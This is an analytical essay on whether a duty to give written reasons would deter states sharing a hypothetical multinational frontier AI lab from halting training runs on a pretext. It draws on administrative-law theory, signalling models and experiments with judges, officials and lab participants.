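# Whether mandatory written reasons deter pretextual vetoes or invite boilerplate

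## What would a reasons duty ask of a member that halts training?

A reasons duty requires a decision to come with a written statement of its grounds. Public bodies in many countries work under one. American agencies have to explain their rules to the courts that review them, and Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Union's institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. Supporters expect such a duty to make officials think before they act and to let everyone else check their reasons, while sceptics expect officials to reuse the same few safe paragraphs every time.

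The same disagreement arises over a hypothetical advanced AI laboratory that several states own and govern together, where any one of them can halt the training of a new model. A member could use that power to prevent a real danger, or to gain a private advantage while citing safety. A duty to give written reasons might deter the second use, or the member might file boilerplate and halt training anyway.

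### The shared lab and the halt right

Frontier AI means models at or near the current state of the art. A developer produces one in a training run, a single long computation on a very large number of specialised chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that training the most capable systems takes months and occupies a large fraction of a company's computing power. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, project that the cost of a leading run will rise from about half a billion dollars in 2025 to about $6.6 billion in 2028, when the computing cluster behind it will cost about $20.6 billion. They warn that the method behind these figures has significant limitations, but the rising cost explains why mid-sized economies talk about pooling their money.

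From here on, "shared lab" means a frontier AI laboratory that several states jointly own and govern. No such lab exists. Abecassis and colleagues, who would like to see one, wrote in November 2025 that multinational frontier AI development had no direct precedent, and they looked for models in CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus. Any claim about how a shared lab's members would behave is therefore an inference from other settings.

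A halt right lets one member stop a training run without the others' consent. Founders might grant it because they do not trust a majority to weigh a catastrophe properly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that enforce agreed rules, sets out the case for giving every approver a veto: AI development would need the consent of all major stakeholders, which may be a fair demand when the consequences could reach all of humanity. It also gives the main objection, that major states would probably not accept an indefinite bar on their own frontier research.

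Even a short halt is expensive. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) puts the average life of an AI chip at four years. A $20.6 billion cluster left idle for three months would therefore lose a sixteenth of its working life, or roughly $1.3 billion of hardware. In practice the hardware loss would be smaller, because a laboratory would find other work for some of the machines, but the estimate leaves out salaries and the ground lost to competitors.

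All the members would bear that loss, while the member that halts training might keep the gain to itself. It may have a national AI programme that needs time to catch up. It may be in a dispute with a partner over tariffs or a border and want leverage. Or it may expect the finished model to strengthen a rival entitled to use it, and prefer that nobody has it. Designers of joint projects already worry about such conduct. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that states with significant influence over programme funding might favour projects that help their domestic industries, and their proposal would let the institution expel a member for deliberately obstructing its mission.

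### What the published proposals provide

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international facility with a monopoly on advanced AI. The facility would have methods for aborting a training run at signs of dangerous capabilities, and it would stop building and wait for new evidence whenever it could not prove its models safe. The paper does not specify who decides that the signs are present, by what vote, or with what explanation.

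*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, contains the nearest thing to a right to halt training. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite consortium, and comes with a draft treaty. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and, in the main version of the proposal, the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Forethought's examples of major decisions include the choice of contractor, the constraints on the model's values, and the dates for deploying a model or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The examples don't include a pause in training, but members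 would also adopt a safety policy by a two-thirds vote, and they could include conditions for a pause in it.

The leaders of all nine founding members would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. On a plain reading, any of the nine could use them to stop a training run that it had failed to stop by vote. Forethought proposes the switches as a guard against American defection, for example if the United States took full control of the data centres once AGI existed, and it attaches no duty to give reasons. Any such duty would have to let a government halt training at once and file its reasons with the halt or very soon after, because a government that thinks a partner is seizing the laboratory cannot wait to have its reasons written and approved.

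Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a board of political representatives that takes major decisions by weighted supermajority. In their chapters on governance and membership, they give no single state the right to halt training and do not require states to explain their votes. They do provide for a board of independent experts to audit how the institution applies its safety framework, and founders who want a member's reasons reviewed could start with that board.

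Other designers would rather not have a single-member veto. Belfield thinks that consensus rules risk gridlock, and expects that in an American-led project Washington would decide after notifying or consulting its allies, who could object and, as a last resort, withdraw. Abecassis and colleagues want a streamlined structure that avoids lengthy consensus procedures. Vetoes do appear in plans for restraining AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that does not include a joint laboratory, gives each member of its Executive Council a veto over the decisions of its technical body. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) calls on AI companies to publish a register of decisions, which is similar to a reasons duty but applies to companies rather than to states that share a laboratory. In the five plans for a joint project, the rules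 on collective decisions do not require a member that halts or vetoes to say why.

A member's motives for halting training on a pretext would also depend on which plan is adopted. Hausenloy and colleagues and Forethought both propose that members ban frontier training outside the project. A member would then have little frontier work of its own to protect by delaying the project, but its halt would stop most or all frontier work in the member states, which would give it more bargaining power. Abecassis and colleagues expect members' own AI companies to build on the joint models, so each government would have domestic firms with a stake in the timetable.

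### Member M and its three filings

Suppose that five states run a shared lab. Six weeks into a three-month run, the staff test an intermediate version of the model and find it better at breaking into computer systems than anyone had forecast. One of the five, member M, halts the run. The founding treaty obliges M to file a risk rationale, the document in which a halting member states the danger it sees and its evidence. M could file any of these:

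- (a) M writes that it halted the run because of "unacceptable safety risks", and leaves it there.
- (b) M names the test, the result and the forecast that the result exceeded. It explains why the laboratory's present security could not contain a model with that ability, and says which further test would satisfy it. M believes all this and halted because of it.
- (c) M files a text as specific as (b), perhaps the same text word for word. But M's ministers had settled on a halt before the test took place, because a company at home needs another four months to bring out a competing model.

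Filing (a) is boilerplate, standard text that would fit many decisions and contains nothing specific to this one. Filing (c) is a pretext, a stated reason that is not M's actual reason for the decision. Everything in filing (c) may be true, and the test result may be alarming, but M would have halted training without that result.

Governments seldom have only one motive, and M's security service may fear the model while its industry ministry welcomes the delay. One can ask whether M would have halted without the danger, and whether it would have halted without the commercial gain. The halt was sincere if only the danger made a difference, and pretextual if only the gain did. If M needed both reasons to halt, or if either would have been enough, the halt is not clearly sincere or pretextual, and the treaty's drafters would have to decide how much commercial motive to allow.

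### Three duties of rising strength

A duty to state a reason is the weakest rule the founders could write. A clerk can enforce it by checking that a document has arrived. Any of M's three filings would satisfy it, including the one that cites "unacceptable safety risks."

A duty to state an adequate reason needs adequacy review, in which someone else checks whether the stated reasons are specific, supported and connected to the decision. The generic filing (a) fails this review, but both detailed filings pass, the honest one and the one that hides M's interest in its company. A shared lab would give a reviewer a good deal of evidence. Belfield expects the partners in a joint project to share some information about when a run will take place, how long it will last, and how much computing power and which datasets it will use. He also suggests that the project might produce risk assessments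 before training and evaluations before deployment. A reviewer could check M's stated reasons against that record, but M could also use it to construct a good pretext.

The founders could go further and oblige M to state the true reason. Filing (c) breaches that duty, but someone has to prove the breach, and a reviewer who reads only the filing cannot tell (c) from (b) when the wording is the same. Proof has to come from outside the text: the date of the ministers' decision, their correspondence with the company, M's silence about similar results in earlier runs, or its refusal to lift the halt after the model has passed the test M asked for. M's partners could see the last two. The ministers' papers are in M's archives, which a sovereign state does not normally open to a laboratory's review board.

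### Why pretext and boilerplate are different faults

M's options fall into four cases, because a filing can have a fault in its motive (pretext), a fault in its text (boilerplate), both or neither.

| | Specific text | Generic text |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere motive** | M halts over the test result and explains it in detail: filing (b) | M halts over the test result and writes only "unacceptable safety risks": filing (a) |
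| **Pretextual motive** | M halts to help its company and builds a detailed case on the test result: filing (c) | M halts to help its company and writes only "unacceptable safety risks": filing (a) again |

The generic filing appears in both rows, so M's partners can't infer M's motive from it. A sincere government might write so little for several reasons. Its evidence may come from an intelligence source that it will not expose. Its engineers may have a strong suspicion but no test that confirms it yet. A small member may lack the staff to write a technical case quickly. Under the secrecy rule for the decision register in *Who Can Say No?*, classification covers the content of a record but never its existence. This rule would help in the first case, because M could file a sealed rationale and its partners would at least know that one existed. A reviewer without clearance still could not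 judge it.

Meanwhile, a government with good lawyers and its own people inside the laboratory can easily write filing (c). Detail is evidence of skill and preparation as well as honesty. Adequacy review tests whether the stated reasons are specific, but the partners want to know whether the halt is sincere. A reviewer will therefore pass some well-drafted pretexts and reject some sincere halts that M explained badly. The second error could be much more serious if a rejection restarts the run, because the danger that M could not put into words may be real.

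### Two predictions

Those who expect a reasons duty to restrain M point out that its partners have the same test results and their own experts. M would have to name a danger that those experts would recognise, and in an ordinary week there may be none. It would then have to invent evidence or let the run continue. If M did halt the run, its partners could also quote its signed reasons back to it when it next wanted the opposite. A member with a hidden motive would therefore halt training less often, or wait for a better excuse, even if nobody ever proved the motive.

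Those who expect boilerplate argue that reasons are easy to write. M would readily spend a day drafting them to gain four more months for a national company. Frontier training always involves some uncertainty that M can cite. After a few halts, the members would learn which phrases go unchallenged and all use them. If a reviewer then demanded more detail, M would hire people to supply it. The partners would receive longer documents but face just as many halts, and sincere members would also have more paperwork.

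Both camps could be right about different rules, since a bare duty to state a reason invites boilerplate far more than a duty backed by review of whether the reason is adequate. Their predictions can still be tested. If the duty restrains members, halts with no recognisable danger behind them should become rarer once it applies. If it only produces boilerplate, the number of halts should stay about the same while the stated reasons become more alike. Fewer halts overall would not settle the matter by itself, because the members that stopped halting might be sincere ones with evidence they could not show.

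## Why would having to write reasons change a decision?

A duty to give reasons doesn't take away a member's power to halt training. Member M, whose ministers wanted a four-month delay to help a domestic company, could still file its risk rationale and stop the run. If the duty restrains M, it can only do so indirectly, through what M learns while drafting the reasons or what other governments can later do with them.

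### How a written reason might restrain its author

Having to write reasons may make officials think through a decision. A minister who has to explain why a test result justifies a halt may discover while drafting that it doesn't. American judges speak of judgments that "will not write", meaning conclusions that seemed right until someone tried to justify them on paper. Drafting also involves other people. Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, reports the argument that agencies which must explain themselves take advice from a wider range of professions, and that review by lay judges can offset experts' overconfidence and tunnel vision. M's ministers would need engineers' help to write a detailed rationale, and an engineer might object that the result was not unusual.

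That benefit depends on when M writes. In *The Reasons for Reasons*, Daly wants courts to disregard, or at least examine more closely, reasons that officials first offer after deciding. Officials would then have to consider the possible grounds while they could still change their minds. In an emergency, M would stop the run first and write afterwards, so writing could not affect the decision to halt, but it could still affect whether the halt lasts a week or four months.

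Stating a reason also commits its author to treating similar cases the same way. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made this argument in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", and restated it in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) with an everyday example. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because the forecast is for rain implies that he will carry one whenever the forecast is for rain. The reason covers more cases than the decision does, so giving it is like making a promise about cases that haven't come up yet. If M files its detailed rationale about the hacking test, it implies that any model with a similar result should stop as long as security remains as weak, including a later model that M's own ministry is impatient to use.

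Giving a reason commits the writer only presumptively to applying it in later cases, and writers find ways around the commitment. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948) the United States Supreme Court struck down racial restrictions in private property deeds because private discrimination becomes the state's act when the state's courts enforce it. Applied consistently, that reason would also have covered discriminatory wills and the use of trespass law to exclude people by race. The Court never extended it to those cases, and Schauer cites *Shelley* as a much-discussed example of what lawyers call an unprincipled decision. He also observes that courts anxious about future cases give narrow reasons. M could do the same by tying its rationale to one test on one date. Or it could write "unacceptable safety risks", which covers every model but binds M to nothing, because M decides each time which risks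 are unacceptable. Fear of commitment is therefore a motive for boilerplate, unless somebody has the power to send the filing back.

A written reason gives a reviewer something to check. M's partners can compare a claim about a hacking test with the test itself, but a halt without reasons makes no claim for them to refute. Metzger, in *Remarks of Gillian E. Metzger*, describes judging as a process of offering reasons that others can try to refute, and thinks it fairly uncontroversial that this constrains judges. In the United States, judges who reviewed agencies' rules came to focus on the explanation instead of the policy, a practice known as hard-look review. Martin Shapiro (1992) used the evolution of American law to predict what would happen to the European Community's requirement to give reasons. On that view, a modest duty to explain can grow into serious review once courts start testing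 what officials write.

Written reasons also put M's reputation at risk. If its partners later learn that the ministers chose to halt before the test took place, they can hold the signed document against M and may discount its next warning. If M had given no reasons, they would have only a suspicion. This risk deters M only if the truth is likely to come out and M expects to need its partners' trust again.

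The political theorist Jon Elster used the phrase "the civilising force of hypocrisy" to describe how people who argue in public have to offer reasons they can openly admit to, and then have to act on them. M cannot write that its company needs four more months, so it has to write about danger and behave as if danger were its concern. That means helping to pay for better security and lifting the halt once the model passes the agreed test. M might get six weeks of delay instead of sixteen, even if nobody exposes it and its ministers feel no shame.

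### The case that reasons come afterwards

Sceptics answer that people decide first and find their reasons later. The best-known version of this view comes from the American legal realists, who flourished in the 1930s. Joseph Hutcheson, a Texas judge, argued in 1929 that judges begin with a hunch about who should win and then look for law to support it. Jerome Frank, a New York lawyer who later became a federal judge, added that the hunch depends more on the judge's politics, personality and feelings about the parties than on legal rules. Their contemporary Karl Llewellyn suspected that judges follow rules, but rarely the ones in the lawbooks. For example, a judge who believed that mining companies should win would side with the company against both a miners' union and a neighbour complaining of damage, giving a different legal justification each time.

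Schauer reports that lawyers now widely accept that judicial opinions make a choice look as if earlier cases had compelled it. He also cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argued in 2001 that moral judgments come from intuition and that reasoning mostly comes afterward.

The sceptics also think that reasons are easy to find. The legal scholar Duncan Kennedy argued that judges always have enough respectable "moves" to escape even the clearest rule. Martin Shapiro was interested in duties to give reasons, but in 1988 he wrote of American agencies that "agencies can lie; this is mostly what they do these days" (quoted in Stephenson). He said they did this by hiring more lawyers and covering their guesses in data and analysis. Some defenders of hard-look review concede that this happens but consider it exceptional.

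This is a serious objection to the idea that writing makes officials think. It is a weaker objection to the other mechanisms, because M's partners can test a rationale, or quote it back at M, whether M composed it before or after deciding. A reason composed after the decision can also be true. Schauer points out that a baseball umpire calls a pitch without conscious thought and still applies the rules, and that a chess master's instinctive moves are expert moves. Likewise, a safety engineer may be right to be alarmed by a test result a day before she can explain why.

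The disagreement is over how often a member that wants to halt would be unable to find a presentable reason. If it can always find one, the duty to write reasons won't prevent any halts. Schauer thinks the corresponding question about judges has no general answer, since legal rules may decide most contract appeals but very little in the Supreme Court's most political cases. In a shared lab, the answer would depend on how much the members had agreed in advance about which results justify a halt, because clear thresholds make it harder to invent a reason.

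### What effort can tell a reviewer who cannot judge the reasons

Stephenson concedes most of the sceptics' case by assuming that judges cannot follow an agency's scientific argument, that its staff can produce a plausible argument for anything, and that the work is expensive. He argues that the expense makes the explanation informative. An agency would not spend heavily on defending a rule it hardly cared about, so a thorough record shows that the agency values the rule. Compiling the record is a costly signal, an act that conveys information because only some kinds of actor find it worth the expense.

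The theory needs two assumptions. First, judges must be able to tell roughly how much work went into a record, which its length, detail and polish are enough to show. Second, rules that are worth more to the agency must, on average, also be worth more to the court. The court and the agency may still disagree about how large a benefit would justify the cost.

Stephenson illustrates this with an imaginary rule from OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator. The rule will save between 0 and 20 lives a year. The court considers every number in that range equally likely, so its first estimate is 10, while OSHA knows the true figure. OSHA wants the rule if it saves more than 12 lives, but the court would want 18. The court then reasons as follows:

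1. OSHA adopted the rule, so the true figure must be above 12. The court's estimate rises to 16, the midpoint between 12 and 20, which is still too low.
2. OSHA also filed a detailed record, and the court judges that preparing it cost OSHA as much as four more lives saved would be worth to it. OSHA would not have paid that for a rule that saved fewer than 16 lives.
3. The true figure must therefore lie between 16 and 20. The estimate rises to 18, and the court upholds the rule.

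The court need not have understood any of the record. If the rule had saved only 14 lives, OSHA would have dropped it, because compiling the record would have taken more effort than the rule was worth to the agency. Critics of hard-look review use the term ossification for agencies abandoning rules because they take too much effort to defend. Stephenson replies that getting agencies to abandon rules they value little may be what the review should achieve.

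He also infers that once judges realise that agencies with large legal staffs can write impressive records easily, those agencies have to write even more impressive ones to prove the same commitment. In a shared lab, eighty pages from a large member might show no more commitment than ten from a small one.

Judges do not describe their work in the terms of Stephenson's theory, although he answers that buyers of used cars understand hidden defects without studying economics. He admits that he cannot fully explain why an agency would prove its commitment through paperwork when it could use its money or political capital in other ways. He offers testable predictions but doesn't test them, so his theory gives a possible reason why explanations help reviewers, without evidence of how much they help.

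### Three members and one price

An invented example shows what the theory implies for a halt right. Any of three members can halt a run, but writing an adequate risk rationale would take 6 units of money and staff time. A sincere member has seen a real danger and values the halt at 10 units. An idle objector wants to make a gesture for voters at home and values it at 4. A rival wants to delay the run while it finishes a competing model, and values the halt at 15. Each member halts the run if it values the halt at more than 6.

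| Member | Value of the halt | Net gain if the rationale costs 6 | Net gain if it costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere member | 10 | 4, so it halts | −2, so it does not halt |
| Idle objector | 4 | −2, so it does not halt | −8, so it does not halt |
| Rival bent on delay | 15 | 9, so it halts | 3, so it halts |

Without a duty to give reasons, the idle objector, the sincere member and the rival would all halt. A duty with a burden of 6 deters only the idle objector. If the three are equally common, this raises the share of halts that are sincere from a third to a half. If partners tried to stop the rival too by demanding longer and better rationales, they would deter the sincere member first, and at a burden of 12 every remaining halt would come from the rival. No single burden stops the rival and spares the sincere member, because the rival wants the halt more.

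The problem is the assumption about correlated preferences. An agency that badly wants a safety rule has probably found that the rule saves many lives, which the court also cares about. A member that badly wants a halt may have found a danger, or it may have calculated how much its national company would gain from a four-month halt. In the second case, the member gains from the halt and its partners lose. Their preferences could even be negatively correlated. A run that is going well produces the model that the partners most want and the member's company most fears, so the member may be keenest to halt when halting hurts its partners most. This isn't certain, since a more capable model may also be more dangerous.

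Stephenson acknowledges that the correlation fails if an agency cares only about things the court considers irrelevant, and the court then learns nothing from the agency's effort. He expects mixed motives to be more common, and argues that the court can still learn something from effort in those cases. In his example, OSHA values both the lives saved and a political benefit, each worth between 0 and 20, and it acts if the total exceeds 10. The court counts only lives and wants at least 15. According to Stephenson, if producing the record took effort that OSHA considered equivalent to 10 lives, the court's estimate of the lives saved would rise to 15, which is just enough.

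That figure holds only if the two benefits rise and fall together, but he also allows that the rule might save nobody and still bring the full political benefit. If the two are independent, the same record raises the court's estimate only to about 13.3, and OSHA would have to spend 15 to win. The principle still holds, but private motives weaken the signal more than he calculates. If a member has both a real fear and a commercial interest, its partners could still learn something from its effort, but they would need to see a lot of it.

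A duty to give reasons could stop the rival if lying took more effort than telling the truth. Suppose that an honest rationale still takes 6 units of effort, but a rival with no danger to report would need 16 to construct a case that got past its partners' experts. The halt is worth only 15 units of effort to the rival, so it lets the run continue. Lying is harder here because the experts check the rationale's claims. Stephenson's basic model deliberately leaves out such checking by assuming that the court understands none of the agency's reasons. An extension of the model comes closer to including it by allowing a good record to take more effort for uninformed agencies.

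Even with good checking, a rival could wait for a week when a test really had gone badly, then cite the result for 6 like anyone else. Polished wording is also getting easier to produce. Daly noted that templates and drop-down menus had already made standard reasons easy to write, before software could draft an entire rationale.

### Whether a costlier halt makes members better informed

So far we have assumed that each member knows what the halt is worth to it. In practice, a government must decide how hard to look for danger, and a duty to give reasons may also affect that choice. In *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise* (2007), Stephenson models an agency that can do research before deciding whether to act. The more resources it puts into research, the more likely it is to learn the true effect of acting. He then examines how the amount of research changes when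 an overseer makes acting more burdensome, for instance by adding procedures.

How a greater burden on acting affects an agency's research depends on what the agency would do if the research turned up nothing. If it would act anyway, the burden makes it do more research, and if it would leave things alone, the burden makes it do less. Information is most useful to an undecided agency, because a new fact is most likely to change its choice. The burden brings an agency that is inclined to act closer to indecision and moves a reluctant one further from it.

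Let *b* be the uncertain benefit of acting and *k* its cost. If an agency would act without more information, perfect information is worth the average loss it would avoid, E[max(*k* − *b*, 0)], which grows with *k*. If the agency would do nothing, perfect information is worth the average gain it would otherwise miss, E[max(*b* − *k*, 0)], which shrinks as *k* grows.

We can apply this to halting with some more invented numbers. A halt is worth 20 to a member if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is safe. A nervous member puts the chance of danger at 50%, and a relaxed member puts it at 10%. The burden of halting is 4 for each of them at first, and a stricter duty to give reasons raises it to 8.

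- The nervous member would halt without further evidence at either cost, since its expected benefit is 10. A conclusive test would save it the cost of a pointless halt half the time, so the test is worth 2 before the change and 4 after it.
- The relaxed member would not halt without evidence, since its expected benefit is only 2. A conclusive test would reveal a danger one time in ten. That is worth 1.6 when halting costs 4, but only 1.2 when it costs 8.

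The stricter duty thus gives the nervous member more reason to investigate before it stops everyone's work, but it gives the relaxed member less reason to look. The second effect matters a good deal if the founders granted the halt right in case one government noticed what the others had missed. Stephenson shows that even an overseer more sceptical of action than the agency may want to subsidise action if doing so makes the agency learn enough. A shared lab could do something similar by lending engineers to any member that needed help with its rationale, though making rationales easier to write would also bring back idle objections.

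This result also depends on both sides preferring action more as its true benefit rises. Stephenson calls that assumption often sensible but not always true. M's ministers get their four months whether the model is dangerous or safe, so a further test cannot change their decision, though they might still commission one to have something to cite.

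## Do people act differently in experiments when they must explain themselves?

Stephenson's models predict how people respond when explaining takes effort, but he did not observe anyone's behavior. Experimenters can do so by giving two groups the same temptation or the same legal case, making only one group explain itself, and comparing what the groups do.

### People who hold money for someone else

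In *Bureaucratic Reasoning*, Stiglitz, a law professor at Cornell, reports experiments on fiduciary duty, the duty of someone who holds a power or fund for another person's benefit. Each participant received money and instructions for distributing it. The correct distribution depended on information only the participant had, and participants gained by keeping the money. For example, an instruction might be to give away most of the money if a hidden card is red and only a little if it is black. Someone who sees a red card can then keep more by pretending it was black.

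Stiglitz required some participants to give reasons for their choice and varied whether a third party would review the choice. He wanted the participants to resemble bureaucrats applying a statute. M would be in much the same position, because a treaty would set the terms of its halt right and M would know its own motive better than its partners did.

Having to give reasons strongly deterred abuse, but mainly when someone would review whether the reasons were reasonable. Stiglitz's later essay on his book *The Reasoning State* suggests that unreviewed reasons have slightly more effect. He reports that having to give reasons made participants follow the instructions more often, particularly when they expected a review. On either account, founders who required written reasons but let nobody assess them would lose much of the benefit.

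Stiglitz explains the value of review with a game about two coins, one real gold and one fake. He hides one in each fist, and you keep the coin in the hand you choose while he keeps the other. If he tells you to pick the left hand, you have no reason to believe him, even though he knows which coin is real. You could believe him if he let you or an independent person inspect the coins first. M could let its partners check a test result by running the test again, but it would be much harder to let them check a motive.

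Reasons also affect the people who read them. Stiglitz (2022), in *Reasoning Dividends*, a chapter of the same book, examined how observers judged the decisions from his experiments and found that their trust depended on the decision itself and, separately, on the procedure behind it. The legal scholar Kevin Stack, in *Putting Agency Reason-Giving to the Test*, points out that reasons improved observers' opinions most when the decision looked dubious. This could help a member with a pretext, because its halt would look dubious and it would therefore gain the most from a well-reasoned filing that went through review.

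Stack also notes that the experiments did not test whether people who give a reason feel bound by it in later cases, the commitment Schauer described. Stiglitz agrees that this needs testing. He wants to add partisanship to the experiments and find out when reason-giving stops working. He has since studied real contracting officials in *Empty Reasons?* (2025).

### Explaining a lie to someone who knows the truth

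Xiao (2012), in *Justification and Cooperation*, examined what happens when an explanation has no consequences for the person who gives it. A computer picked one of three ways to divide money between two strangers, A and B: $10 for A and $2 for B, $7 each, or $5 for A and $9 for B. Only A saw the computer's choice. A then reported a division to B, and each received the reported amount, so A could always get $10, by lying if necessary. In a second version, B first decided whether to play, and each received $4 if B declined. If B agreed to play, B was trusting A to be honest, which made a lie harder to excuse.

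About half of the 334 participants were in sessions where A had to write at least two explanations for the report. A different player B read the explanations and also saw the true division. The explanations did not affect anyone's pay, everyone stayed anonymous, and A's own partner never learned the true division. The comparison group differed only in that A did not have to explain anything; an outside player still saw the true division and the report.

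When the computer had picked $7 each and B had chosen to trust A, 63% of the 43 players who did not have to explain themselves lied, compared with 39% of the 44 who did. Xiao found no significant difference in any of the five other comparisons.

Only one of the six comparisons was significant, and that result could be due to chance. If explaining had no effect, six independent comparisons would still produce at least one result this strong about 11% of the time. But Xiao had predicted that the effect would be most likely in this condition, where a lie broke the most norms.

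Xiao's theory is that having to explain a choice makes people think about what their reader would approve of. In the model, a person who takes action *s* gets

U(*s*) = π(*s*) − *k* · |π(*s*) − π(*s\**)|

where π is the money from an action, *s\** is the action that the person thinks the reader wants, and *k* is the person's sensitivity to the reader's opinion, which rises when the person has to explain. Suppose that a lie earns $10 and the truth earns $7. If the reader expects the truth, the lie is worth only 10 − 3*k*, and the person will be honest if *k* is greater than 1. If the person thinks the reader would accept the lie, the person lies whatever the value of *k*.

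Xiao's survey of the participants' beliefs fits this theory. In the condition where explaining reduced lying, 88% of the players who had to explain thought their reader wanted the truth. When the computer picked $5 for A and $9 for B, only about a quarter thought so, probably because a lie could correct the unequal division. Having to explain did not significantly reduce lying in that case.

This gives the members of a shared lab another reason to agree in advance which test results justify a halt. M would then know which excuses its partners would reject.

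Explaining oneself can even make people more selfish. Xiao cites a 2011 experiment by Andreoni and Rao in which people dividing money with a stranger were more selfish when they could send the stranger a message. They were more generous when the stranger could write to them. If governments respond similarly, M's partners should be able to question M as well as read its filing.

### Judges who write before they decide

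A player who lies for $10 knows they are lying. A government can also be biased without noticing. If it resents a partner, for example, it may read an ambiguous test result as alarming. Having to give written reasons might help such a government even though it has no pretext to hide.

Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, studied this kind of bias in 145 serving judges from Zhejiang province in China. The judges read about a woman who chased three robbers in her car, hit their motorcycle and killed one of them. They had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or was guilty of manslaughter. Half of them also read that she was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe, a fact with no bearing on self-defence. Liu told some judges to decide directly, some to write their reasons first, and some to wait for one minute before deciding. The average sentences,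 in years, were as follows:

| Procedure | No mention of a bribe | Bribe mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Wait one minute first | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Having judges write their reasons first cut the effect of the bribe by about three-quarters, but the groups were small and the reduction was significant only at the 10% level. The bribe had no significant effect on the conviction rate under any of the three procedures. A second case gives Liu's interpretation some support. In that case, the extra fact was a recent theft conviction, which Chinese law requires judges to consider. It added about a year to the sentence whether or not the judges wrote first. Writing seems to have reduced the influence of an irrelevant fact without reducing that of a relevant one.

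A one-minute wait worked about as well as writing, so the benefit may come from taking longer to think. A member that halted a run in an emergency and wrote its reasons afterwards would miss that benefit.

*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), the published version of the research, adds an experiment in which judges delegated the writing, much as American judges leave drafts to their law clerks. Delegation reinforced their biases. This is a bad sign for requiring governments to give written reasons, because ministers normally decide and leave the drafting to officials.

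A separate set of experiments in Liu's dissertation tested the effect of publicity with 184 judges. Liu told some of them that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions anonymously, but this made no detectable difference. Liu suggests that the prospect may have been too weak to affect them.

Several studies show that written reasons can leave out important influences on a decision. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal, and varied legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. According to Liu, the judges were more likely to convict a defendant who showed no sympathy for his victim. Their written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's lack of sympathy.

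Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found that such decisions influenced them anyway, although the judges rarely mentioned them. The interests of M's company could similarly influence the halt without appearing in the filing. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify a biased result.

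### When the rule and good judgment disagree

The bribe in Liu's robbery case was plainly irrelevant. A shared lab would also face harder cases, such as a model that passes every agreed test while M's engineers still distrust it. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) observe that earlier research had looked at judges' biases but not at conflicts between a formal rule and the fair result. They designed four experiments to test whether giving reasons makes people less willing to depart from the rule in such conflicts, and registered their plans in advance. They also examine precedent, such as whether a court that bends a rule in a hard case influences the next easy case, and whether giving reasons changes the strength of that influence.

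One of Liu's experiments comes close to testing the same question. Judges had to decide whether to reduce the compensation owed by a poor man who had injured someone while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle. The victim spent 56 days in hospital, and the law required the man to pay more than he could easily afford. Judges who wrote their reasons before deciding were more inclined to follow the law. If governments behave the same way, a duty to give reasons would favour halts that fit an agreed threshold over halts based on a well-founded suspicion that no threshold covers.

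### Answering to an audience with known views

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs or actions to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock had proposed an answer in 1985, which Xiao summarises. People who have not yet taken a position and do not know their audience's views try to anticipate objections and criticise their own reasoning. If they know the audience's views, they tend to adopt a position it will accept. If they have already taken a position, they work hard to find arguments for it.

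The experiments that Xiao cites also had mixed results. When participants did not know their audience's views, accountability made them less overconfident and less inclined to keep spending money on failing projects. In other studies it made people more averse to losses and more attracted to compromises, but did not change how much they neglected background statistics. A government that had to justify a halt might therefore choose a compromise, such as a two-week halt instead of a four-month one, without thinking any harder about the danger.

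M would usually face the conditions that Tetlock considered unfavourable, because it would know that its partners accept safety as a reason and reject commercial advantage. In filing (c), the detailed pretext, its ministers would also have decided on a halt before anyone began to draft. The founders could restore some uncertainty by choosing the reviewers from a large pool of experts after M had filed, so that M could not write for particular people. This wouldn't help if the ministers had already made up their minds.

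Christensen and Moynihan tested accountability on politicians. They asked 889 Danish city councillors and 2,109 members of the public which of two elderly care providers had the more satisfied users. The figures took some arithmetic to interpret, but only one answer was correct. When one provider was public and the other private, councillors answered correctly 92% of the time if the answer suited their politics and 57% of the time if it did not.

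The researchers then told some participants that they would have to justify their answers. Members of the public became less biased, but councillors became more biased. Laziness doesn't explain the councillors' result, because in a companion experiment both groups studied the information harder when they expected to justify themselves. The councillors may have used the extra effort to defend positions they had already taken in public. The evidence for the improvement among the public is weaker, and Christensen called it only suggestive in an earlier conference abstract, *Justification Requirements as a Debiasing Measure Against Motivated Interpretations of Factual Information?*

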